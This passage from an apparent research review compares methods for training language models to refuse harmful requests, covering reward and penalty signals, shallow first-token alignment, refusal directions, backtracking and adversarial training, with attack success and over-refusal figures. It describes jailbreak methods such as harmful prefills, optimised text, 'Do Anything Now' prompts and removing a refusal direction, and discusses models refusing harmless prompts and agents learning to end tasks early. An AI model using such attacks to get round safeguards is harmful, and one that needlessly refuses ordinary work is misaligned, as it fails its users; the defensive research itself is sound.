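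TARS also did better than circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to redirect its internal activity when it begins to produce harmful material. On safe but alarming prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model had a slightly better balance than an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers. A Mistral model with the same defence often answered safe prompts with gibberish. Because these models differ in size, origin and earlier training, the comparison can help somebody choose a defence but provides little evidence about the effects of rewards and penalties.

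Two smaller experiments in the study are more informative about the training signal. In one, the researchers replaced the safety reward on harmful prompts with a general reward for good answers. The resulting models showed nearly the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but over a narrower range. Changing the reward therefore moved the models along the trade-off more than it improved the trade-off. In the other experiment, the researchers trained the starting model harder on example responses before RL. This made its responses less varied, and RL then produced a worse trade-off, as would be expected if RL can only reinforce or penalise responses the model produces.

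The best-matched comparison between DPO and GRPO comes from research on therapy chatbots. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter chatbot with each method, using the same starting model, the same reward and about 18,000 scored conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1 for therapeutic skill, the untrained model scored 0.20, DPO 0.31 and GRPO 0.61. SFT on transcripts of human therapists scored 0.14, below the untrained model. DPO penalises rejected responses and GRPO penalises below-average ones, so the difference between them probably has more to do with GRPO learning from fresh responses than with penalties as such. Refusals may also be easier to learn from fixed examples than therapeutic skill, which a model has to build up over a conversation.

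### Changing the balance of reward and penalty

DPO normally weights the pull towards the preferred answer and the push away from the rejected one equally. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the two weights while keeping the safety data the same. Their experiment is the closest of these to a test of penalty strength in refusal training.

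Their method estimates how much the request reduces the model's uncertainty about each answer, a quantity called mutual information. It then gives less weight to whichever answer has more of it, on the theory that the model is likely to overfit to that one. If I_w and I_l are the values for the preferred and rejected answers, the weights are

preferred: 2I_l^1.5 / (I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5)

rejected: 2I_w^1.5 / (I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5).

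The reward and penalty weights always add up to 2. If the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the reward weight is about 0.52 and the penalty weight about 1.48, so the penalty counts nearly three times as much. For harmful requests, the preferred, safe answer tended to have the higher mutual information, so the method usually shifts weight from rewarding refusals to penalising harmful answers, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a way to restore balance.

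Qwen2-7B gave safe answers to 80.5% of StrongREJECT's undisguised harmful requests before training, 84.0% after ordinary DPO and 92.0% after the full method. Changing the weights alone raised DPO's result only to 85.3%, or about four more requests out of 313. The full method also rescales each update, which gave 86.6% on its own. Most of the gain came from using the two changes together, so it can't be credited to stronger penalties alone.

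The improvement over DPO also appeared in two other models, by 3.2 and 6.8 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest and did not measure over-refusal, so a model that had simply become more likely to refuse requests in general would have produced similar results.

The therapy chatbot experiment is a cleaner test of a penalty, but in a setting further from refusals. The chatbot's reward was the sum of nine skill scores, each between 0 and 1, minus λ for every safety violation. The average violation rate was 0.38 in the untrained model, and training reduced it to 0.13 with λ at 0.1 but raised it to 0.43 with λ at 0. These ratings came from the same automated judge that supplied the training rewards, but clinicians who did not know which model they were rating also found a lower violation rate in the penalised model, down from 0.38 to 0.20.

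A very small penalty of 0.1 per violation was enough, equivalent to losing 0.6 of a point on the six-point scale for a single skill. The penalised chatbot also scored higher for skill than the unpenalised one (0.59 against 0.53), so avoiding violations did not make it less useful.

Three of the four violations, however, are failures to act, such as not responding to signs of a crisis. The penalty taught the chatbot to act more often, which is nearly the opposite of refusing. The remaining one, giving medical advice, resembles harmful compliance, but neither the untrained chatbot nor the penalised one gave medical advice in the test.

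When Huang and colleagues raised λ to 0.2 or 1, training often became unstable. They attribute this to rewards that fell below zero early on. Negative rewards alone should not matter in ordinary GRPO, which uses only each reward's difference from the group's average. Errors by the judge may be a more likely cause. In their check on a separate set of conversations, clinicians agreed with only 61 of the 129 violations it flagged. A larger λ gives such mistakes more influence over which conversations training rewards.

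### When penalties leave nothing good to do

Heavier penalties can also lead a model to avoid the penalised behaviour by doing nothing useful. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) saw this in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, where they gave the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 about 1,500 prompts for nude images and rewarded it for making pictures that did not match the prompt. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the pictures became blurred and shapeless, and a standard measure of their distance from real images rose from 90.9 to 167.5.

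Another reward gave the model a target by scoring images against a version of the prompt that the researchers had shifted towards descriptions of safe pictures. Training also included 7,000 harmless prompts. The unsafe score fell further, to 0.002, while the distance measure was only 98.5. Because the researchers introduced the new target and the harmless prompts together, either could have prevented the collapse. Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a language model on harmful prompts alone, which led it to refuse needlessly.

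A narrower penalty also generalised less well. Kumar and colleagues tested a version that used only descriptions of unsafe images, with no safe ones to steer towards. It suppressed nudity best, with 15 detections across the test images, compared with 31 for the full method and 646 for the original model. But across seven kinds of harmful content, 33.4% of its images were inappropriate, compared with 18.1% for the full method and 48.9% for the original model. An image generator does not refuse requests and has no stock reply like "I can't help with that", but if refusals behave the same way, a penalty without a good alternative could produce strong refusals of the trained requests and weak ones elsewhere.

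In a less formal example, Krishnan and Evans (2025, *RLNVR*) trained a very small language model to write social media posts. They penalised repetition, copying the prompt, lack of variety and other faults, and the penalties could add up to more than a typical reward. The model then copied simple text, including its own instructions, because anything more creative risked several penalties at once. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half of a typical positive reward.

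That rule comes from watching one system during development, not from a controlled comparison. They also changed other parts of the training, and their account gives inconsistent totals for the original penalties. The episode is still a plausible warning for refusal training, where a bare refusal is often the safest response. If a grader deducts points separately for unsafe content, poor tone and inaccuracy, a model could learn that a short refusal avoids all three deductions.

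Zhu and colleagues got good results from penalties alone because their models could already give good answers in place of the penalized ones, so these failures don't contradict their findings.

### Which comparisons isolate the signal

The experiments vary in how much they changed besides the signal, and the cleanest ones measured refusals only partly or not at all.

| Comparison | What else changed | Does it measure refusals? |
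|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: SFT and ORPO | Amount, mix and possibly source of the data | Yes, including over-refusal |
| Guan and colleagues: DPO and steering | The whole method of control | Yes, including over-refusal |
| Kim and colleagues: SFT, DPO and RL | Who wrote the responses, and whether they were fresh | Yes, including over-refusal |
| Zhao and colleagues: DPO with new weights alone | Nothing | Yes, but not over-refusal |
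| Huang and colleagues: λ of 0 and 0.1 | Nothing | No |
| Kumar and colleagues: penalty only and full reward | Harmless prompts | No |
| Krishnan and Evans: large and small penalties | Other parts of the training | No |

The comparison between plain SFT and SFT with reasoning can show only the effect of adding reasoning, not the effect of adding a penalty. The same is true of the comparison between RL with and without reasoning in the TARS study. Kim and colleagues matched the amount of computation, which removes one alternative explanation, but the methods still differ in whether the model imitates a larger model or learns from its own attempts.

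The main evidence for contrasting signals is therefore ORPO's large advantage over SFT on three models, with some support from DPO's results under attack. It is unknown how much of ORPO's advantage would remain if both methods used identical data. Including harmful answers as rejected examples probably helps, particularly if the pairs contrast clearly and the training also covers harmless requests. There is less evidence for making penalties larger, because the one clean change of weights in refusal training had a very small effect.

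None of these experiments varied how consistently a grader rewarded or penalised the same action. The closest evidence on inconsistent signals comes from the therapy chatbot, which improved by the clinicians' ratings even though more than half of its judge's safety flags were probably wrong. This suggests a model can learn from unreliable penalties. But the judge may have made the same mistakes each time, so its signal may have been inaccurate but consistent, and no copy was trained with a better judge for comparison.

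A direct test of whether inconsistent penalties make refusals last longer would train copies of one model on the same prompts and randomly reverse the grader's verdict on, say, 0%, 10% or 20% of harmful answers. Reversals also weaken the average penalty, so each copy with reversals would need a comparison copy trained with a consistent penalty of the same average size. If inconsistency has this effect, as intermittent shocks sometimes did for avoidance in rats, the copies with reversals should refuse harmful requests more reliably than their comparison copies under attack and after further training.

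## Refusals that govern only the first words, and training that reaches further

A model can reliably refuse harmful requests in ordinary tests even if safety training has changed little beyond how its responses begin. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training typically changed mainly the probabilities of the first few tokens, leaving those of later tokens nearly the same as in the base model, the version before post-training. This shallow alignment makes refusals fragile, because a response that starts without a refusal tends to continue much as the base model would have continued it.

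### Why later words change so little

Base models already tend to finish a refusal once they have begun one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency to continue a response as it began "autoregressive consistency". Suppose a base model opens with a refusal for 2% of harmful requests and completes 98% of the refusals it opens, so that it refuses about 2% of those requests. If training makes it open with a refusal 99% of the time and changes nothing else, it refuses about 97% of them. But the model also tends to finish harmful answers once it has begun them, and this training does nothing to change that.

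Training might change only the first words of a refusal because of how the basic update works. When training rewards or imitates a token of probability p, the token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, its score rises in proportion to 0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.99, which the model would almost certainly have written anyway, the factor is only 0.01. Penalties have the same limitation, because once a harmful answer is under way, its next words may also have probabilities near 0.99, and a penalty then barely lowers their scores.

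Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for SFT and DPO. Roughly, if the base model is almost certain of every token after some point in a response, training will mostly change the tokens before that point. The proof covers DPO's rejected answers as well as its preferred ones, so adding a penalised example does not remove the problem. The proof assumes that the network's outputs change smoothly with its parameters and that each training step is small, with a stricter limit on step size when there are more steps. A training run that is long or uses large steps could therefore change later tokens without contradicting the theorem.

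The theory's most doubtful assumption is that the model is nearly certain of the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probabilities that two base Llama models gave to each next token. The probabilities rose steeply over the first few tokens, then levelled off at around 0.5. They treat this as support for a softer version of the assumption, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. But at 0.5, a later token still gets half of the largest possible push from training, so the theory explains why training favours the first words better than it explains why the rest would hardly change.

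Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that the training signal weakens later in a response because later tokens depend on longer chains of context, while early tokens influence everything that follows. They do not prove this, and it seems too general, because models learn to write the later parts of long programs and proofs. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting weak training only where the model can already guess what comes next.

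Bach and colleagues count the tokens to which a base model assigns a higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart does, and treat the count as evidence of unfinished training. For harmful requests, they found about 45 such tokens at the start of a response and 35 further on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. But each model's probabilities add up to one, so the base model must assign a higher probability to some tokens wherever the two models differ. The count alone therefore can't show that training is incomplete. Bach and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety.

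The theorem does not cover RL, although the factor 1 − p also appears in the basic RL update. RL also gives a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening, because the model rarely produces one.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Lyu and colleagues extend this to harmful text anywhere in a response. For each training example, they take a refusal, try inserting a short harmful passage at 32 points in it, and find the point at which the model is most likely to continue the harmful text. They then train the model to return to refusing from there. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of attacks that put harmful text into the responses of three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each range covers harmful passages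 of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text further on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3 | 76.6–85.8 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8–20.9 | 18.4–34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst point | 6.5–21.2 | 2.7–5.9 |

All three copies learned by SFT, with no penalty for harmful answers, and half of the training weight went to ordinary instructions. The large differences between them therefore come from where the refusal appeared in the example responses. The earlier finding that SFT gave weaker protection than ORPO may be partly due to the kind of examples used for SFT.

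The third method also helped against attacks unlike those in training. Attacks that use computer-optimised text succeeded 34.5% of the time against the original model and 2.5% of the time after training. The success rates of two kinds of attack in which another model rewrites the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. The baseline for these comparisons is the original model, not the copy with extra training on ordinary refusals, so some of the gain may come from the additional safety data. The main results include no measure of over-refusal or general ability.

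Bach and colleagues use a penalty to lower the scores, in harmful contexts, of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the safety-trained one. At the same time, the model learns to imitate an exaggerated version of the safety-trained model, with scores equal to 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On five tests of general ability, no score fell by more than 1.2 points, but none of the tests measured over-refusal.

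On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues also compared their method with the examples that Qi and colleagues proposed. Attacks with a harmful opening succeeded 0.5% of the time against the new method and 0.8% against the older one, down from 23.0%. Attacks using computer-optimised text succeeded 0.4% and 1.6% of the time, respectively. Penalising individual tokens added little to what imitating good recoveries had already achieved.

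### A single direction for refusing

Refusals can depend on a small part of a model's internal activity, as well as on a small part of its response. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single refusal direction, of the kind described in the last section, largely controlled refusing in each model they studied. Removing it stopped the model from refusing, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues later argued that there are several such directions. In either case, someone who can edit the model's internal activity needs to change only a small part of it, so these refusals are easier to disable than ones that depend on many separate patterns.

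The parameters behind refusals seem less concentrated. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into its base model, then tested it on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original base model answered. The base model refused eight of the prompts with all the attention heads copied, and 61 with all the MLP layers copied, which process each token separately. MLP layers hold most of the parameters in such models, so we would expect copying them to have the larger effect.

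Copying only the most effective group of MLP layers, a seventh of the total, produced 13 refusals. This was about a fifth of the effect of copying them all, so the effect was only modestly concentrated. The copied MLP layers also brought back 33 of 100 mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, so useful and needless refusals could not be cleanly separated at this level of detail.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asks why refusals for very different requests share a direction, and traces much of the answer to their first words. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", each example pushes the model's final layer towards the same pattern, the one that produces "I". A quantity called stable rank measures how far a set of changes spreads over different directions. For the first words of the training refusals it is

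1 ÷ (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word).

This number is 1 if all the refusals begin the same way, 2 if half of them do, and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often. The pattern inside the network is more complicated because the model's existing predictions and its earlier layers also shape the changes. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the stable rank of the internal activity behind refusals was about 1 to 3.

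In an experiment published in August 2026, Labunets tested whether varied wording spreads this activity out. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, giving each copy example refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and compared the copies when each first reached a refusal rate of about 60%. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer of their refusals.

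This change to training data is easy to make, but the evidence comes from one small model and harmless questions. The test removed only one direction, and it doesn't show how well the refusals would hold up if somebody removed several or used adversarial prompts. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence. The result still suggests a weakness in rewards that depend on a set phrase, as AlphaAlign's does, because they encourage the model to begin every refusal the same way.

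Labunets also compared published versions of OLMo 2 from successive training stages. A direction that controlled refusals was already present after SFT and stayed much the same through DPO and RL. Removing it had a larger effect after the later stages than after SFT. The stages used different data, so the comparison can't show that DPO or RL made refusals easier to remove. But adding stages that use penalties as well as rewards evidently did not spread refusals across more directions.

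### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model can also lose its inclination to refuse between its reasoning and its answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse, and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusing rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the standard text that closes the reasoning, and the model complied. Models with better safety records showed little or none of this drop, which the paper calls the refusal cliff.

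The drop came largely from a few attention heads in the later layers. Switching off a small number of them brought attack success below 10% in poorly aligned models. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned on only the safety examples with the largest drops. They report that this made models about as safe as training on all the usual safety data, while using less than 2% of it.

The probe may partly detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its examples of normal responses came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning might then mean only that the model has detected a harmful subject. The drop would still show that this information loses its influence just before the answer.

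Because of the cliff, good reasoning does not guarantee a refusal, so rewards for reasoning, such as SARA, also need a strong signal on the answer.

### Rewarding a model for backing out

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, train a model to withdraw harmful text after writing it. The model produces a command that specifies the kind of violation and the number of tokens to delete. Separate software removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there.

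Training has two stages. For SFT, Sel and colleagues insert a harmful passage into a good response at a place where it fits the context. The model learns to give the deletion command and continue with the original text, which supplies a safe continuation in the model's own style. They made 300,000 such examples. In the RL stage, which uses GRPO, a second model acts as critic and assigns these rewards:

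| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without backtracking | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |

The penalty for needless deletions determines how sure the model should be that a passage is a violation before deleting it. Suppose its corrections always succeed and a passage has probability v of being a violation. Deleting the passage gives an average reward of 1.5v − 0.5, and leaving it gives 1 − 2v, so deleting is better when v is above about 43%. If needless deletions received +1, like other safe responses, deleting would never reduce the model's reward.

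The design gives a clean response and a well-corrected one the same reward. The only incentive to avoid the violation is the risk of failing to correct it, and that risk shrinks as the model gets better at correcting. Sel and colleagues compared four versions of each model. The first two columns of attack success rates (in percent) cover five models with one to nine billion parameters.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Harmful text inside the response | Computer-optimised text |
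|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28 | 68–81 | 65.6 |
| RL without backtracking | 22–25 | 61–72 | 62.6 |
| SFT with backtracking | 14–17 | 3–6 | 6.6 |
| SFT and RL with backtracking | 1–2 | 3–7 | 4.7 |

Rewarding safe responses and penalising violations achieved little without backtracking. SFT alone provided nearly all the protection against harmful text inside the response, and RL mainly helped with plain requests. The full method passed a test on two kinds of attack absent from its training data, computer-optimised attacks (including a version aimed at the backtracking itself) and attacks that change how the software chooses tokens. On one set of requests, it cut the success rate of the second kind from 54.9% to 3.7%.

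When Sel and colleagues prevented a fully trained model from backtracking, attack success on plain requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the instruction-tuned model. By this measure, most of the protection came from the model withdrawing harmful text it had written, and only a small part from a learned tendency not to write it. The protection also relies on software to delete the withdrawn text, and the developer of an open model does not control that software after release.

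Sel and colleagues also tested critics of different quality. Their main critic was right about 98% of the time on 100 test cases, and a weaker one was right 82% of the time. Plain requests succeeded as attacks 1–2% of the time with the better critic and 2–4% with the weaker one. More mistakes in the training signal did not strengthen refusals, but they did little damage. As with the therapy chatbot's judge, though, the mistakes may have been consistent.

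Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original scores. Over-refusal is a bigger worry, and Sel and colleagues report no benchmark for it. The main reward does not discourage refusing harmless requests, because any response without a violation earns +1, even a needless refusal. Imitating good answers throughout RL may help prevent this, but mathematics questions would not test whether it does.

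### Learning from its own failures under attack

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) trains a model towards an alternative at every token of a harmful answer, whereas a penalty only discourages the answer. The model receives an adversarial version of a harmful request and writes a response. A frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", receives the request in its plain form, which it would normally refuse. At each point in the harmful response, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the attacked model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

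The loss at each token is the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible next tokens, where p is the attacked model's probability and q is the teacher's. A token that the attacked model gives 50% and the teacher gives 1% adds about 2 to the sum, while one that both give 50% adds nothing. The method therefore penalises most heavily the words that the model favours only because of the attack. Training uses only responses that a judge considers harmful, and is repeated over several rounds with new attacks.

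Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that SFT on fixed refusals can leave open whether a model recovers from a harmful opening. Two models can fit the training refusals equally well even if one always recovers and the other never does. The proof treats a model's behaviour after different openings as independent, which is not true of a real network, so it doesn't predict what a trained model will do.

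They also derive a guarantee for their own approach. If K is the total difference between the attacked model and its teacher over the rest of a response, their chances of returning to a refusal differ by at most √(K/2). For example, if the teacher returns to a refusal 90% of the time and K is 0.02, the attacked model does so at least 80% of the time. The guarantee is of little use if the teacher seldom returns to a refusal. It also doesn't fully apply to the actual training, which simplifies the calculation.

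The experiments compared the method with DAT, an earlier form of adversarial training that rewards fixed refusals and penalises the tokens of harmful answers. The next table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five kinds of attack got past the model's refusal, and the percentage of 250 safe but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests that got through | Safe prompts answered |
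|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 100 | 84.0 |
| | DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
| | Self-distillation | 14 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 100 | 80.0 |
| | DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| | Self-distillation | 8 | 44.0 |

Self-distillation protected both models much better than DAT did, but it also made the Qwen model refuse more than two-thirds of the safe prompts. The model's refusal rate on harmless prompts with double meanings, such as "killing" a computer process, rose from 8% to 68%, which suggests that it often responded to alarming words. General knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in refusals.

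The test requests were new, but the kinds of attack were the same as in training. The result therefore shows that the protection extended to new subjects, but not whether it would hold against a new kind of attack. The closest test to an unfamiliar attack forced the model's response to begin with compliant text. Eight tokens of this text were enough to eliminate DAT's direct refusals on Qwen, and its responses then mostly became repetitive or stopped. The self-distilled model still often refused or steered away from the request, though its advantage narrowed as the forced opening grew longer.

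The two methods also differed in how varied their refusals were. Across 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen gave one identical reply 99.7% of the time, while the self-distilled version gave 99,981 different replies. DAT made its stock refusal more likely and other refusals much less likely. Self-distillation raised the probability of refusals in general, including wordings that were not training targets. This is closer to an aversion that doesn't depend on wording, but the needless refusals show that the model had not learned precisely what to avoid.

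Training also included harmless prompts, on which the model had to stay close to its earlier behaviour. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the safe prompts that sounded alarming with this safeguard, and none without it. The final Llama model still answered only 44.0% of the test prompts, even though half of its harmless training prompts resembled harmful ones.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

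Developers can train an attacking model alongside the one they want to protect, instead of preparing attacks separately for each round. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this with GRPO, updating the two models in turn. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is 1 minus a score for how far its response achieved the attacker's aim. On harmless requests, its reward is a score for helpfulness, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

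An attacker that keeps improving could also slow the fading of GRPO's signal, because a new attack is more likely to succeed in some attempts and fail in others. Consistent with this, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defender 21.8% of the time when the researchers had trained the attacker beforehand, compared with 32.1% when they started with an untrained one. But results varied widely among the three runs of each version, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

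Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, once against an attacker of the same size and once against a 14-billion-parameter one. They compared the results with those of AdvGame, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender on preference pairs. The first three columns of results show attack success rates and the last two show over-refusal rates, all in percent.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
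|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Trained with 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 18.8 | 5.6 |

Training against the stronger attacker made the defender safer, but also made it refuse more harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only slightly, unlike with self-distillation. A separate reward for helping with harmless requests may explain some of the difference, since self-distillation is only meant to preserve the model's previous behaviour on them. However, the two studies used different models and attacks. The defender's scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

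Protection was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Nearly a quarter of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of jailbreaks unlike those the attacker learned to write, still succeeded against the better defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this happened because their attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests, which left the defender with little variety to learn from. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording varied did not solve the problem, because different words could still express the same strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training, but they have not tested either.

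## Penalising bad conduct or rewarding good conduct

Refusal training mostly teaches a model what to decline. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that learned prohibitions are fragile and that developers should instead give AI systems positive aims, such as protecting people. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that prohibitions are the part of good conduct that training can teach most reliably. Neither includes an experiment, and both rely on premises that fit refusals poorly. The most relevant experiment is in OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which found that rewarding good conduct had broad effects that partly withstood attempts to undo them. It did not compare this with penalising bad conduct.

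### The signal and the behaviour

A developer has to choose a signal (reward or penalty) and a behaviour to teach (something to do or something to avoid). All four combinations are possible:

| Signal | Something to avoid: helping with an attack | Something to do: warning of a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 for refusing to help | +1 for giving the warning |
| Penalty | −1 for helping | −1 for leaving out the warning |

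Rewarding refusals therefore still teaches a prohibition. Conversely, the penalties for the therapy chatbot mostly taught it to do something, such as respond to signs of a crisis. Turner and Cheng disagree mainly about which behaviour to teach. Both also draw conclusions about reward and penalty signals, but evidence about which behaviour to teach doesn't settle which signal to use, or vice versa.

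### Turner's case for positive aims

Turner's argument uses shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope to explain how values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, describes shards as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Shards form when a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

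Turner gives the example of a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later, she happens to turn towards some nearby juice, which puts it in front of her, and she drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the drinking. She then learns to go and find juice from further away. Each new habit leads to a situation where an older one brings a reward, and eventually the habits develop into planning.

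Suppose developers penalise an AI for killing people, and it learns a strong tendency not to. If it is about to kill somebody and holds back, the result may be better than it predicted, which may strengthen the tendency a little. But holding back doesn't lead to more situations that would strengthen it further. Turner therefore expects the prohibition to stay "stubby" while the AI's other aims grow more sophisticated. If killing would make those aims easier to achieve, the AI may find plans in which the killing isn't obvious enough to activate the prohibition. An aim of protecting people, however, could grow as the baby's pursuit of juice did.

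Turner describes parts of this as "current guesses and intuitions", and the theory behind it is also tentative. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a research team working on the idea, predicts that sophisticated shards will get around simpler ones that conflict with them, but its author thought the theory was "probably not going to pan out".

The argument also assumes that the learner's actions affect what it encounters next. In ordinary refusal training, developers choose the prompts, so neither refusing nor helping brings the model more of them. Something like Turner's chain could still form within a long response. Rewarding a reasoning model for offering a safe alternative also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, such as working out what the user needs. A bare refusal involves fewer such steps. The argument may therefore apply better to safe-completions and to agents than to a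 chatbot that learns to give a stock refusal.

### How much the outcome varies

One commenter on Turner's post replied that learning depends on how much the learner's choices affect the outcome. A baby near some juice gets a reward only if it goes to the juice. Most of an AI's choices lead to nobody being killed, so the AI can learn little from comparing their results. A positive aim can have the same problem, because somebody who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever they do, and somebody in a desert gets none.

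The same lack of variation weakens the training signal as refusals improve, whether developers reward refusing or penalise complying. On this view, Turner compared an aim that the baby often fails to achieve with a prohibition that the AI almost always obeys, which may explain why the two develop differently.

Another commenter compared drinking juice with avoiding mouldy food, which can also take several steps, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. The commenter suggested that a prohibition on killing might become sophisticated too if it were very easy to kill people by accident, because obeying it would take skill. Someone replied that the prohibition would become more sophisticated, but maintained that a difference remained, because pursuing juice tends to lead to more juice, whereas an AI does not refrain from killing in order to get more chances to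 refrain.

If the lack of variation is the problem, developers can look for the rare cases where the model still fails. Training against an attacking model does this by changing the requests. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, search among the model's responses instead. (This is not the Zhao whose team changed the weights in DPO.) Their method learns where to find low-reward responses and adds a term to ordinary RL that makes them less likely. They report a better balance between average reward and the risk of bad responses than with standard RL, and more resistance to attacks. This is evidence that penalties can help if training finds enough failures to penalise, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the search.

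### Whether the zero point matters

A commenter also objected that rewards and penalties do not differ in principle. If one action earns 1 point more than another, it should not matter whether they earn 1 and 0 or 0 and −1. The commenter then noticed that the scores themselves do matter when the learner can influence whether it faces the choice at all.

Rewarding refusal and penalising compliance can affect an agent differently, even if refusing earns 1 point more than complying in both cases. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of the harmful instructions it meets and earns 0 if it avoids meeting one. If refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, the agent earns 0.9 on average from each harmful instruction, so training encourages it to seek them out. If refusing earns 0 and complying earns −1, the agent loses 0.1 on average from each, so training encourages it to avoid them, perhaps by ending its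 task early. These incentives do not arise when a chatbot gives one response to each prompt that its developers choose, but they could affect agents that collect several rewards during a task.

Turner answered that the objection is "only true for optimal policies", meaning learners that have already found the behaviour with the highest reward. He argued that during learning, a positive reward strengthens the processes that produced an action and extends them to new situations, while a negative reward weakens them. Two learners could therefore develop different habits even if the same behaviour would be best for both.

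This answer is only partly right. In the simplest case, the constant shift makes no difference to the average update at any stage of learning. Limited samples can still lead the two schemes to learn differently, but Turner gives no evidence that these differences favour rewards. A developer testing the idea would have to avoid methods such as GRPO, which remove the shift by subtracting the group's average reward.

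### Cheng's case for prohibitions

Cheng's paper, published in March 2026, starts from the claim that preferences are too complicated to specify. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how much they care about accuracy, tone and length. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model trained on preferences learns superficial signs of a good answer. One such sign is agreement with the user, because human raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct.

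Cheng argues that mistakes, by contrast, can each be checked separately, do not depend on the context, and belong to a list that people could in principle complete. Each new prohibition rules out some responses and never readmits any, so Cheng concludes that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response will be acceptable. The argument borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of favourable cases can prove it.

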